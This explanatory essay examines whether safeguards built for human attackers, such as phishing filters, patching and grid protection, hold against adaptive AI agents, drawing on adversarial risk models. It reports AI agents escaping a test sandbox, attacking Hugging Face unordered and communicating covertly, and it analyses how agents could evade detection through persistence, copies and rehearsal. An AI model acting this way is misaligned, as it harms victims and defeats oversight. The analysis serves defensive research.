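# Defenses built for human attackers and accidents, and whether they hold against AI agents that adapt

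## Why defenses built for people may not fit AI agents

Many of the safeguards that protect society are older than modern AI, and their designers had accidents and human wrongdoers in mind. Email providers filter out fraudulent messages, companies that manufacture DNA check what their customers order, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. Since about 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether strengthened versions of these safeguards would also protect against AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as code, a web browser or online accounts.

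Email filtering illustrates the disagreement. Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data. A filter scans each incoming message for warning signs (a sender with no history, a link to a website registered the day before, wording that matches thousands of other messages sent that morning) and diverts suspicious ones before anybody opens them. If a message gets through, there are other defenses: browsers block malicious sites, operating systems refuse unauthorized access, and staff are trained to be wary. Some phishing still succeeds, but these defenses work tolerably well together, in good part because human attackers face limits.

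Few human attackers have the skill to devise an attack that no security company has seen before, so most reuse tools that defenders already recognize. Researching one recipient properly might take an hour, so most send the same text to thousands of people, and filters pick up the repetition. Human attackers are also slow. Somebody who has stolen a password still has to log in, read through the mailbox and work out what is worth taking, and meanwhile the victim may notice and change the password. Attackers often need accomplices, for instance to open the bank accounts used to move the money, and any accomplice can make a mistake or talk to the police. Fear of prison keeps many capable people from ever trying, and it steers some of the others away from targets that would bring a serious investigation.

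An AI agent may lack some or all of these limits. Once one copy of a model has a skill, every copy has it. The amount of attention an agent can give to a task depends on the available computing power. An agent can go through a stolen mailbox far faster than a person can, and copies of it can fill roles that a criminal would have to recruit people for, although people still have to do the physical work. Software can't be imprisoned. Developers can shut an agent down, but how far that prospect would change its behavior is an open question. Agents also have weaknesses, since they make mistakes and run on hardware that somebody has to pay for and somebody can switch off. How well a defense holds up against AI agents therefore depends a good deal on which human limit it relies on.

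### Accidents, adversaries, misuse and misalignment

An accident is harm that nobody intends, and its cause does not respond to precautions. Installing a lightning rod on one building, for example, does not redirect lightning to another. A bounded adversary is an attacker with limited skill, time, money, attention or willingness to risk punishment. An adaptive adversary observes a defense, learns from failed attempts, and changes its method or target in response.

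A human attacker can adapt, but only within limits. For example, a phisher whose messages stop getting through will reword them, but he has limited time to do it. An opponent that adapts at least as well and can make a hundred thousand attempts is more worrying. A safeguard with an excellent record against accidents can be much less effective against such an opponent, and formal models describe this effect precisely.

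AI can do harm through misuse, when people use it for their own ends, or through misalignment, when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The difference matters for defense because misuse involves a person who can be deterred. A fraudster with an AI agent has more skill and attention than before, but he still has something to lose, and the police can still find him. In a case of misalignment, there is no person behind the attack for a court to deter. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

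### The case for resilience

The best-known argument for relying on ordinary safeguards comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, with effects that may be profound but that people and institutions can manage.

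Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to illustrate the limits of safeguards built into models. Suppose an attacker uses AI to get into a large company. He scans social media for employees who have posted personal details, has a model write a tailored message to each, and uses whatever credentials come back. No single step is malicious in itself. The harm comes from combining the steps, which happens only in the attacker's own program, where the model has no access to it. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from fraud. If developers train models to refuse, they will either block a lot of legitimate work or fail to stop anyone who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that such training deters casual wrongdoers, but they think the primary defenses belong downstream of the model, where harm would occur: in mail systems and browsers, in programs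 that find and repair software flaws, and at the suppliers from whom a would-be bioterrorist has to buy.

This reasoning is strongest when a person combines many small requests. It is weaker when a single agent carries out the whole operation, because the model then has most of the context and its developer can log the entire sequence. But if the agent itself is misaligned, the extra context may be of little use, since the system that would have to refuse is the one causing the trouble. Downstream defenses would then matter more than they do against a human phisher, but nobody designed them for a misaligned agent.

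Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. They borrow the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who present it alongside risk analysis, precaution and legal liability as a way to govern new technology. Risk analysis and precaution require somebody to identify the danger before release, which is difficult with AI. Liability comes afterwards, when it may be unclear who or what caused the damage. Resilience means acting beforehand to reduce the damage from an attack, an accident or the sudden spread of a dangerous capability. Such a capability could spread through an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

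They sort the measures into four groups:

1. Protection for the foundations of democracy in general, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
2. Groundwork for good policy and good technical defenses, such as research funding, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical expertise in government.
3. Measures that help however AI develops, among them early warning systems, defenses against known AI risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
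4. Measures that spread power over AI more widely: more competition, including open releases of models, wide access to AI for defense, and several regulators in place of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe groups 1 to 3 as policies nobody will regret, but they do not claim this for group 4. Making AI widely available helps against people who abuse it, because no single company or government then holds all the power, though they acknowledge that it might also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Containing a superintelligence would require central control over the technology, which is nearly the opposite policy. They advise pursuing group 4 cautiously and being ready to change course.

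Nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's detailed argument is about people who misuse AI. On misalignment, they write that the main defense "again, lies downstream", and that the work already needed against misuse, such as making critical infrastructure harder to break into in advance and improving cybersecurity, will also protect against misaligned AI. They add that organizations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that takes commands absurdly literally would fail early. Developers can also examine the insides of a model, which defenders can rarely do with an enemy, and financial controls and safety regulations add further layers of protection. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

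These are mostly reasons to think that a dangerous misaligned agent will not get far inside an organization. They are much weaker evidence on whether a mail filter or a bank's fraud controls would hold against one that did. According to the essay, phishing defenses improved over decades against human attackers, but it gives no separate argument that the lessons carry over to AI agents. Other researchers have begun to work on that gap. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies resilience directly to loss of control and gives it two aims. The first is to keep incidents from growing past the point where recovery is possible. The second is to make sure that society can survive its own countermeasures, such as an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure.

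### What restricting access can buy

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal. He largely agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy but disagreed about safety. He thought the dangers could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in a second essay for the Knight Institute.

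They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. The policy worked to some degree for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The techniques are public, and by their estimate freely available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restriction can't delay the spread any longer than that. A longer delay would require governments to license new models, then limit open-weight releases, then perhaps control what researchers may publish. These measures would still depend on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough that made training cheaper could break. The damage would be worse if nobody had strengthened other defenses in the meantime. Resilience spreads protection over many places, so that no one failure is decisive.

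Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from the history of computer security. When worms first spread through the internet, the lasting solution was better browsers and operating systems, faster patching, and payments to people who reported flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that search for software flaws at a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders, who know their own systems best, made them standard tools. Whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do is a separate dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a while teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline, that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now, and that resilience requires patient coordination from the American federal government, which has been bad at it.

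This argument is persuasive about misuse, at least on the point that a delay of a few months helps little unless somebody uses it. It applies less well to misalignment. The few months are an estimate of how long a capability takes to spread from the leading companies to people who might abuse it. A misaligned agent could appear before that, inside a leading company and running on its most capable model, when few defenders outside have anything comparable. Past worms also spread by methods that their human authors had fixed in advance, so the makers of browsers and operating systems could study a worm that stayed the same while they worked.

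There is also little evidence yet on whether resilience measures work in an AI setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts guided and to which both Princeton authors contributed, describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools that detect AI-generated content are not. The report's examples of resilience measures, such as offline backups, vaccine stockpiles and checks on DNA orders, come from precedents that did not involve AI. Funding is also a problem because everyone benefits from resilience, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it is hard to prepare for incidents of a kind that has never happened.

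### The comparison with an intelligence service

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project objected to extending the proposal from human attackers to AI. The group, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people as a result. It argues that ordinary cybersecurity is a special case in which defenders can safely make some simplifying assumptions.

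The AI Futures Project contends that a hostile superintelligence would break, all together, three assumptions that defenders can make today. The first is that they know who is on their side. They don't have to worry, for example, that a spam filter is working against its user. The second is that an attacker will devote fewer resources to any one target than a state could. Most people are safe from expert attackers because experts have limited attention and wouldn't bother with them. The third is that the legal order will survive. A hacker may escape arrest for a time but will never abolish the laws against hacking.

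The group illustrates what then changes with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably stop not-Mossad, but they will do nothing against Mossad, because an organization with that much patience and money will find another way in. Spy agencies therefore go beyond ordinary computer security and put great effort into making sure that their own people are not working for the other side. No computer security is good enough to let the CIA stop worrying about Russian spies on its staff. The corresponding step with AI is alignment, which means building systems that do not want to harm anyone. On this view, relying on downstream defenses is like relying on a good password against Mossad.

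The point about known friends seems the strongest of the three because it does not depend on superintelligence. It applies as soon as an organization gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts. The Mossad comparison proves less than it seems to. Real intelligence services fail, prefer easy targets, and worry about exposure, which is why their likely victims still use locks, encryption and guards. The joke also allows for only two kinds of attacker, while an agent could easily be much more persistent than a criminal and much weaker than Mossad.

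The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what they can access, belong in any safety plan. It thinks they are most useful early on, while AI is near human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It also accepts that such measures might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable, but it expects that AI will.

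Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the critique in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They felt that it mostly talked past them and declined to answer it point by point. They did restate that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design, and that controlling AI without aligning it does not look especially hard. The claim about outside limits deserves more attention than either side gives it. If a bank requires two people to approve a payment, that rule stays in place however clever a thief becomes, though the thief might still deceive both people or steal from a bank without the rule.

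Later that year the two camps jointly published an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that it should not be the last or only line of defense, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and withhold the power it would need to cause a catastrophe. The *AI 2027* side expects controls other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while the Princeton side expects them to keep helping. The Princeton side concedes that its framework would have failed or stopped being useful if AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do were built and deployed within a decade. Much of the disagreement over defenses is therefore about how capable agents will become, and how soon.

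Agents in late 2026 already fall somewhere between the phisher and the intelligence service. They can find software flaws that nobody knew about. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person had ordered the attack. The agents had secretly communicated through message boards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois quoted in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), faulted OpenAI for relying on a single assessment at the start of the test, because a long-running task can acquire new capabilities.

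### Five ways a defense can keep its value

People who ask whether a defense "works" against AI agents may mean quite different things. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that helps to separate them. It traces harm from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to its wider impact. Avoidance measures come before the harmful use, defense before the initial harm, and remedy before the wider impact. Avoidance can mean making the harmful act harder or threatening to punish it, and only the threat relies on fear. A slightly finer list is useful for judging particular safeguards, and phishing provides an example of each entry.

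1. A defense can prevent the harm. The filter blocks the message and the attacker finds no other way in.
2. It can delay the attacker. A rule that a second employee must confirm large payments may hold up a theft until the next morning, which helps if somebody uses the night to discover it.
3. It can raise the attacker's cost. A company that keeps its staff's names and addresses off the internet forces a phisher to dig for them. This does little against an opponent with plenty of whatever the defense makes it spend.
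4. It can reveal the attack. An alert about a login from an unfamiliar device stops nothing, but it tells the defenders that they have an intruder.
5. It can limit the damage. If only a few employees can open the sensitive files, most stolen passwords are worth little.

A defense can lose one of these and keep another. Hugging Face did not keep OpenAI's agents out, but it noticed the attack and reported it to the FBI. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts that Hugging Face did not yet know who or what was responsible when it made the report.

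## How an opponent that adapts changes what a defense is worth

Operators of electric grids follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to still meet all demand after any single component fails. The rule works well against storms and worn-out equipment because they seldom take out several lines at once. When they do, those lines are very unlikely to be the worst possible combination, but an attacker can choose that combination.

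Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, calculated how much damage an attacker could do by choosing which power lines to cut. They used a hypothetical 69-line grid that is a standard engineering test case, and valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at $1,000. They then searched for the four lines whose loss would do the most damage, and found that losing them would cost $915,023 an hour. If four lines failed at random, they would be those four about once in 860,000 times. A planner who worries only about chance can reasonably ignore that combination, but an attacker would look for it first.

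### The usual formula for risk

Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect against terrorism are based on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula makes sense for accidents such as floods.

Tony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula can mislead when an attacker chooses where to strike. One of his objections is that it leaves out correlations among its three parts. Suppose guards make a building impregnable on half of all days and leave it open on the other half, a successful attack causes a loss of 100, and an attacker strikes on one day in two. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25 a day. That is correct if the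 attacker picks his days at random, but if he watches the guards and comes only on the open days, every attack succeeds and the expected loss is 50 a day.

Cox also objected that the scores for separate sites do not add up to a total risk or show how best to divide a budget, and that the numbers behind them are subjective and ambiguous. More broadly, he objected to treating the attacker's decision as a probability for experts to estimate. When the attacker adapts, the threat to a site depends partly on how well the defender has protected the other sites.

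### Two routes

In a simple example, an attacker can reach something valuable by route A or route B. An attempt by either route succeeds 80% of the time, and the defender loses 100 if it does, so the expected loss from one attempt is 80. The defender then hardens route A, which cuts the success rate there to 20%.

If chance picks the route with even odds, half of the attempts now cause an average loss of 20 and the other half still cause an average loss of 80, so the expected loss falls to 50. But an attacker who can switch freely takes route B, and the expected loss stays at 80. If the same money could have brought both routes down to 50%, the defender would have done better to spend it that way, because the expected loss would then be 50 however the route is picked.

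Some attackers can't switch routes freely. Suppose an attacker gains as much from a success as the defender loses. After the hardening, an attempt by route A is worth 20 to him and one by route B is worth 80, so he will switch only if the extra cost of using B is less than 60. If the extra cost is higher, perhaps because he would have to learn new skills or recruit people, he stays with A and the defender's loss falls to 20.

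| Defense | Chance picks the route | Attacker switches freely | Route B costs the attacker more than 60 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Harden A to 20% | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Harden both to 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Hardening A alone is therefore worth 30 against chance, nothing against an attacker who can switch freely, and 60 against one who cannot switch. Switching to another target or method is called substitution, and how hard it is for the attacker matters as much as how strong the defense is.

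When switching routes has an intermediate cost, a defender who doesn't know that cost can spend more on hardening and end up worse off. If route B costs the attacker 30 extra, it is worth 50 to him instead of 80, so he will stay with route A as long as his success rate there is above 50%. Hardening A to cut his success rate from 80% to 51% reduces the expected loss to 51, but cutting it below 50% sends him to route B and raises the loss back to 80.

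The example also shows how AI agents could reduce the value of a defense without attacking it. Suppose learning route B would cost a human attacker 70 and an agent 10. Hardening route A brings the loss down to 20 against the human, but the loss against the agent is 80, even though route A is just as strong.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied how to divide a limited budget among sites, assuming that each unit spent on a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of funding each site in proportion to its importance or risk.

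### Models in which the defender moves first

Cox recommended replacing the risk formula with models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible plan, and then picks the plan whose best response does the least harm. Brown and colleagues, who built many such models at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, add one more step, in which the operator runs whatever remains of the system as cheaply as possible. In symbols, the planner solves

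min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> cost(y)

where w is the choice of what to protect, x is the attacker's choice of what to destroy among the things left unprotected, and y is the way the operator runs the damaged system. The planner works backwards. For each possible attack he finds the cheapest way to keep going, for each defense he finds the attack that makes even this cheapest way most expensive, and then he compares defenses.

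The defender moves first in these models because large defenses are hard to hide. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* argues that investments big enough to matter cannot be hidden from taxpayers, and so cannot be hidden from terrorists. Brown and colleagues also assume that the attacker understands the system perfectly and uses that knowledge to do as much harm as possible. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong but consider it prudent, because an attacker who knows less will do no more damage than the model predicts.

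The best defense in such a model can leave some of the most obvious targets unprotected. On the test grid, Brown and colleagues let the defender protect eight lines. A natural rule is to protect all four lines in the worst attack and then use the other four protections as well as possible. The attacker then switches to a different set of lines, and the damage is $538,192 an hour. That is almost 28% more than under the best plan, which protects only two of the original four lines and limits the damage to $421,028 an hour. The attacker leaves the two unprotected lines alone because, with the right lines protected elsewhere, he can do more damage by attacking something else.

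These results depend on an assumed limit on what the attacker can do, which is four lines in the test grid. For a real grid, Brown and colleagues suggest that it may be conservative enough to assume that terrorists can strike ten substations at once, because it is hard to believe that a group could manage more in one region. That judgment is about human attackers. An AI agent that attacks computers doesn't need a squad for each target, and nobody has decades of experience with such agents from which to estimate how many targets one could strike at once.

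When the limit on the number of attacks is uncertain, a planner should care about how quickly a defense loses value as attacks increase. Brown and colleagues studied the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil. With no protection, an attacker can stop all output by destroying the two storage sites. If the defender protects a backbone of pipes and pumps, an attacker has to destroy at least seven other components to cut the maximum output by more than half. That is enough protection against two or three squads but may not be against thirty. If the defender instead secures a ten-mile zone around each storage site, three-quarters of the capacity survives any conceivable number of attacks, provided that the zones hold.

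Another way to limit substitution is to protect every target at once. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell distinguished measures that protect only one site from border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all sites if they succeed. An attacker can switch from a guarded building to an unguarded one, but switching does not help him if the police have already found him. Powell also analyzed a defender who is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. Misaligned AI makes this uncertainty worse, because terrorists usually announce what they want, whereas even the developers of a misaligned agent may not know what it is pursuing.

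An attacker may also respond to a stronger defense by trying harder. In the model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, more spending on defense can lead the attacker either to reduce effort or to increase it to make up for the lower chance of doing damage. An AI agent's response probably depends on what else it could do with its computing time, since an agent with few other uses for that time gives up little by trying harder.

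### An attacker who does research first

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed that a defender can also make mistakes by overlooking what the attacker might learn. In their example, attack plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

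If the attacker knows only these odds, he picks B. Preparing heavily for B saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where the attack works, or 540,000 on average. Preparing lightly for both saves 480,000, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he turns to plan A, which works 30% of the time. Preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but preparing lightly for both now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The plans and defenses are the same as before, but because the attacker can check before he acts, preparing lightly for both is now the better choice.

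Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan that does best in the worst plausible case, rather than relying on one estimate of what the attacker will do, because a defender seldom knows what an attacker can find out. They also point out that the risk formula doesn't show the attacker's patience. An attacker who strikes only when the odds are very good will succeed more often than one in a hurry, though he waits longer. Waiting is little disadvantage to an AI agent unless its developers are likely to replace it or catch it in the meantime.

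In their example, an attacker who can check both plans has a 28% chance of finding that neither would work, in which case he doesn't attack. They count this as a benefit, which it is for the victims. But it also makes him harder to catch, because the attacks he calls off are the ones that would have failed, and defenders often learn that an attacker exists from a failed attack. An AI agent that could rehearse against its own copy of the victim's software would have the same advantage.

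### What detection is worth

How much those failures matter can be worked out exactly under simple assumptions. Let each try succeed with probability p. When a try fails, the defender catches the attacker with probability q, and otherwise the attacker tries again. Call S the chance that he succeeds before he is caught. Either he succeeds at once, which has probability p, or he fails and gets away, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). In the second case he is back where he started, and his chance is S again. So

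S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The formula gives the chance that an attacker succeeds before being caught. Suppose that one try in a hundred succeeds. If the defender catches 10% of failures, the attacker wins about 9% of the time. If the defender catches only 0.1% of failures, the attacker wins about 91% of the time, after an average of roughly 90 tries, even though each try is no more likely to succeed. The odds are about even when q is close to p, here about 1%.

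The effect of hardening also depends on detection. When the defender catches 10% of failures, halving p to 0.5% cuts the attacker's chance from 9% to about 5%. When the defender catches only 0.1%, the same improvement cuts it from 91% to 83%. If the defender never catches a failure, S is 1 for any p above zero, so hardening only delays the attacker.

Poor detection can go unnoticed for years because human attackers give up. If a defender catches 0.1% of failed attempts, an attacker who quits after 20 failures has only about an 18% chance of getting in, compared with 91% for one who never quits. Where detection is good, the chances are 8% and 9%, so patience hardly matters. A company that has seldom suffered a break-in may therefore have good alarms, or it may have poor alarms and attackers who gave up early. Its own records may not show which. Only a company with poor alarms has much to fear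 from an opponent that differs from earlier ones mainly in persistence. Only experiments can show what q, the share of failed attempts the defender catches, is for an AI intruder.

Arresting a burglar usually stops him for a while, but blocking one copy of an AI agent may leave other copies running. If each copy independently has a 9% chance of getting through, eight copies are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one does, and twenty raise the chance to about 85%. Good detection is still valuable, but much of its value depends on whether catching one copy leads the defender to the others.

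### When the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that p and q are the same for every try, whatever happened before. The 85% figure also assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently. Either assumption can be wrong, and that doesn't always help the attacker.

An attacker who learns from failure raises p over repeated tries, and may also lower q by finding out what sets off the alarm. The defender can learn too. After the first alarm, the defender may close the gap or watch more closely, which makes later tries worse for the attacker than the first. Whether the attacker's chances improve with repeated tries depends on which side learns faster.

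A 1% chance of success can also mean two different things. It may mean that one try in a hundred works, as when an attacker messages a different employee each time and one employee in a hundred is careless. Or it may mean that there is a 1% chance that a lock has a certain flaw. In that case, trying the same trick a hundred times is no better than trying it once, because the flaw is either there or not. An opponent who can try many different tricks is then much more dangerous than one who can only repeat the same trick, however quickly.

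Copies of the same AI model are likely to share skills and blind spots. If twenty copies all try the same thing and succeed or fail together, their chance of success is 9%, compared with 85% if their attempts were independent. Giving them different instructions or letting them share what they learn would raise the figure. But copies that share a method or an account may be easier to catch together. The figure for a given group of agents depends on how different they are as well as how many there are, and could fall almost anywhere in this range.

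Defenders overestimate their layers when they wrongly assume the layers fail independently. Brown and colleagues modeled a person crossing the border near Yuma, Arizona, who picks the route with the least chance of detection. They assumed detection on each stretch of the route was independent of the others so they could multiply the chances of slipping past each one. Ten sensors that each miss 90% of intruders let only 35% past all ten if they fail independently. But if all ten are the same make and one trick fools that make, ten sensors stop an intruder who knows the trick no better than one would.

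The Yuma study also suggests how much secrecy can help a defense. With no improvements, the modeled chance of detection was 4%. Two packages of checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible to the intruder, raised it to 7% and 11%. One hidden field of sensors and two surprise roadblocks on the route he would otherwise choose raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues considered the absolute numbers questionable but the comparison plausible. They warned that the advantage wouldn't last, because people cross the border repeatedly and would eventually learn about the hidden defenses. Agents that share information could learn about them sooner, if one of them gets away to report.

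### What human attackers did

The best-known evidence that attackers switch to other kinds of attack comes from airports. In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere began to install metal detectors, and hijackings dropped steeply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) asked what happened to other kinds of terrorism. Using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how the number of each kind depended on the earlier numbers of every kind. They then tested whether this pattern shifted when each of six policies began.

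Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations increased. Fortifying American embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023), a later review, describes how terrorists attacked fewer embassies and more diplomats outside the walls. A change of tactics could also be deadlier, since the kidnappings of the 1970s caused more casualties than the hijackings they replaced.

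Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as businesses do. When one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they do more of another kind that serves a similar purpose. For example, taking hostages on the ground could bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity, just as hijacking a plane could.

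The size of the switch is less certain. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a program with even moderate rigor. They pooled five studies of airport security. According to the summary by CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programs, tighter security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more events of other kinds. There was no statistically significant effect on hijackings and other events combined.

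That result is weaker than it looks. An effect that isn't statistically significant could still be a real gain or loss that so little data cannot reveal. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they mostly reanalyze the same period. The pooled count also treats hijackings and other events alike, though a hijacking and a bombing can differ enormously in harm. And a study of trends over time cannot easily separate the effect of the detectors from that of anything else that changed in early 1973.

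Research on ordinary crime gives a reason for more optimism. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, point out that criminologists have long studied what happens when a particular crime becomes harder to commit, and have found that a shift to other crimes is "far from inevitable". Often crime also falls in places or against targets that nobody had tried to protect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A burglar who hears that the police are watching one street may avoid the next street as well, because he doesn't know how much of the area they are watching.

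Hsu and Apel tested both ideas on the metal detectors. They looked only at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before 1973, since these groups had something to switch from. Using another database of attacks, they checked whether the trend for each kind of attack, target and weapon changed after the detectors arrived. The groups shifted toward some kinds of attack, but the detectors' protection also spilled over to others. So the evidence supports the view that substitution happens and is sometimes serious, but not that every attack prevented in one place turns up in another.

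Attackers also found ways around the detectors. Between 1978 and 1981, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, hijackers used plastic guns or threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable. The detectors still found metal as well as before. Hijackers had taken about five years to adapt on a noticeable scale, and airports benefited from the detectors in the meantime.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

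Enders and Sandler's explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to humans. Any opponent that can compare several ways to get what it wants will tend to abandon one that has become harder. Where all the routes run through computers, an agent can probably switch between them much more easily than a person can. An agent that has failed to get in through a company's mail server can try its website without training or new accomplices. A defense would then also delay attackers for less time, since a single agent may be able to try in an afternoon what a group of hijackers worked out over years.

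The record of human attackers is a poorer guide to how many alternatives an agent has. Terrorists who wanted publicity could get it in many ways, and an agent that wanted money or computing power could also get them from many places. But an agent that needs one particular file can only use routes that lead to it, and protecting all of them may be feasible. Routes that pass through physical places, such as a laboratory or a warehouse, also remain hard for software to replace.

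Diffusion of benefits may carry over least well to AI agents. It seems to depend a good deal on ignorance and caution. A burglar avoids the street next to a protected one because finding out whether it is protected too is risky and tedious. An agent that could check every street with little risk or effort would learn exactly where the protection ends. But if one alarm were enough for its developers to shut down every copy, checking would be risky, and an agent that took this into account might avoid unprotected targets too.

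## Hardening computer networks

Hardening a computer network means making it harder to break into before an attack. Security agencies have recommended the same main controls for years: install software fixes quickly, expose fewer services to the internet, use logins that phishing can't defeat, give each account as few permissions as possible, and divide the network into separate parts. In November 2026 they repeated this advice for organizations facing attackers who use AI agents. On December 1, British government testers reported that two AI models had taken over a strongly protected simulated company network.

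Some of these controls work about equally well against any attacker, but others have worked partly because skilled attackers were few and busy.

### What each control blocks

A patch is an update that repairs a flaw in a program. Once a machine has the patch, no attacker can use that flaw, however skilled or patient. But when a software maker announces a flaw, attackers also learn where to look, and every machine without the patch stays open to anyone who works out how to use the flaw. Many organizations take days or weeks to install patches, partly because a patch can break other software and needs testing. They often escaped attack during this delay because turning an announcement into a working attack took an expert, and there were too few experts to attack everyone.

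A simple model shows how much the safety of a patching delay depends on attackers being scarce. Suppose attackers who can use the flaw reach a given company at random, on average r times a day, and the company takes w days to install the patch. The chance that at least one arrives before the patch is installed is 1 − e<sup>−rw</sup>. With one visit every 300 days and a 30-day delay, that chance is about 10%. If agents make the visits ten times as frequent, it rises to about 63%, and the company has to patch within three days to bring it back to 10%.

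Defenders already had little time to respond to newly disclosed flaws in October 2026, when security companies used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, the flaws became public on October 21, and the web security firm Cloudflare then saw hacking attempts surge into the millions. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI or how many attempts succeeded, and a simple script can make a great many attempts once a working method circulates. The case is good evidence that owners can't count on having weeks to respond, but we can learn little from it about what AI agents add.

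The number of patches is growing too, because AI helps people find flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. Some people in the industry speculate that the number of flaws reported each year could soon rise tenfold to 480,000, according to The Straits Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era*. Owners who can't install every patch at once fix the most serious flaws first, which made sense when few attackers bothered to find clever uses for minor ones. Siddharth Deshpande of the security company Palo Alto Networks told The Straits Times that agents can combine several less severe flaws into a major attack, so minor flaws matter more than they used to.

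Reducing exposure means taking services off the public internet. A shop's website has to be public, but the login page of its accounting system usually doesn't, and the shop can put that page behind a gateway that admits only staff. Outside attackers can't then test the login page directly, though a flaw in the gateway matters a great deal. This protection doesn't depend on attackers being short of time, whereas a forgotten test server left online was fairly safe only as long as nobody bothered to look for it.

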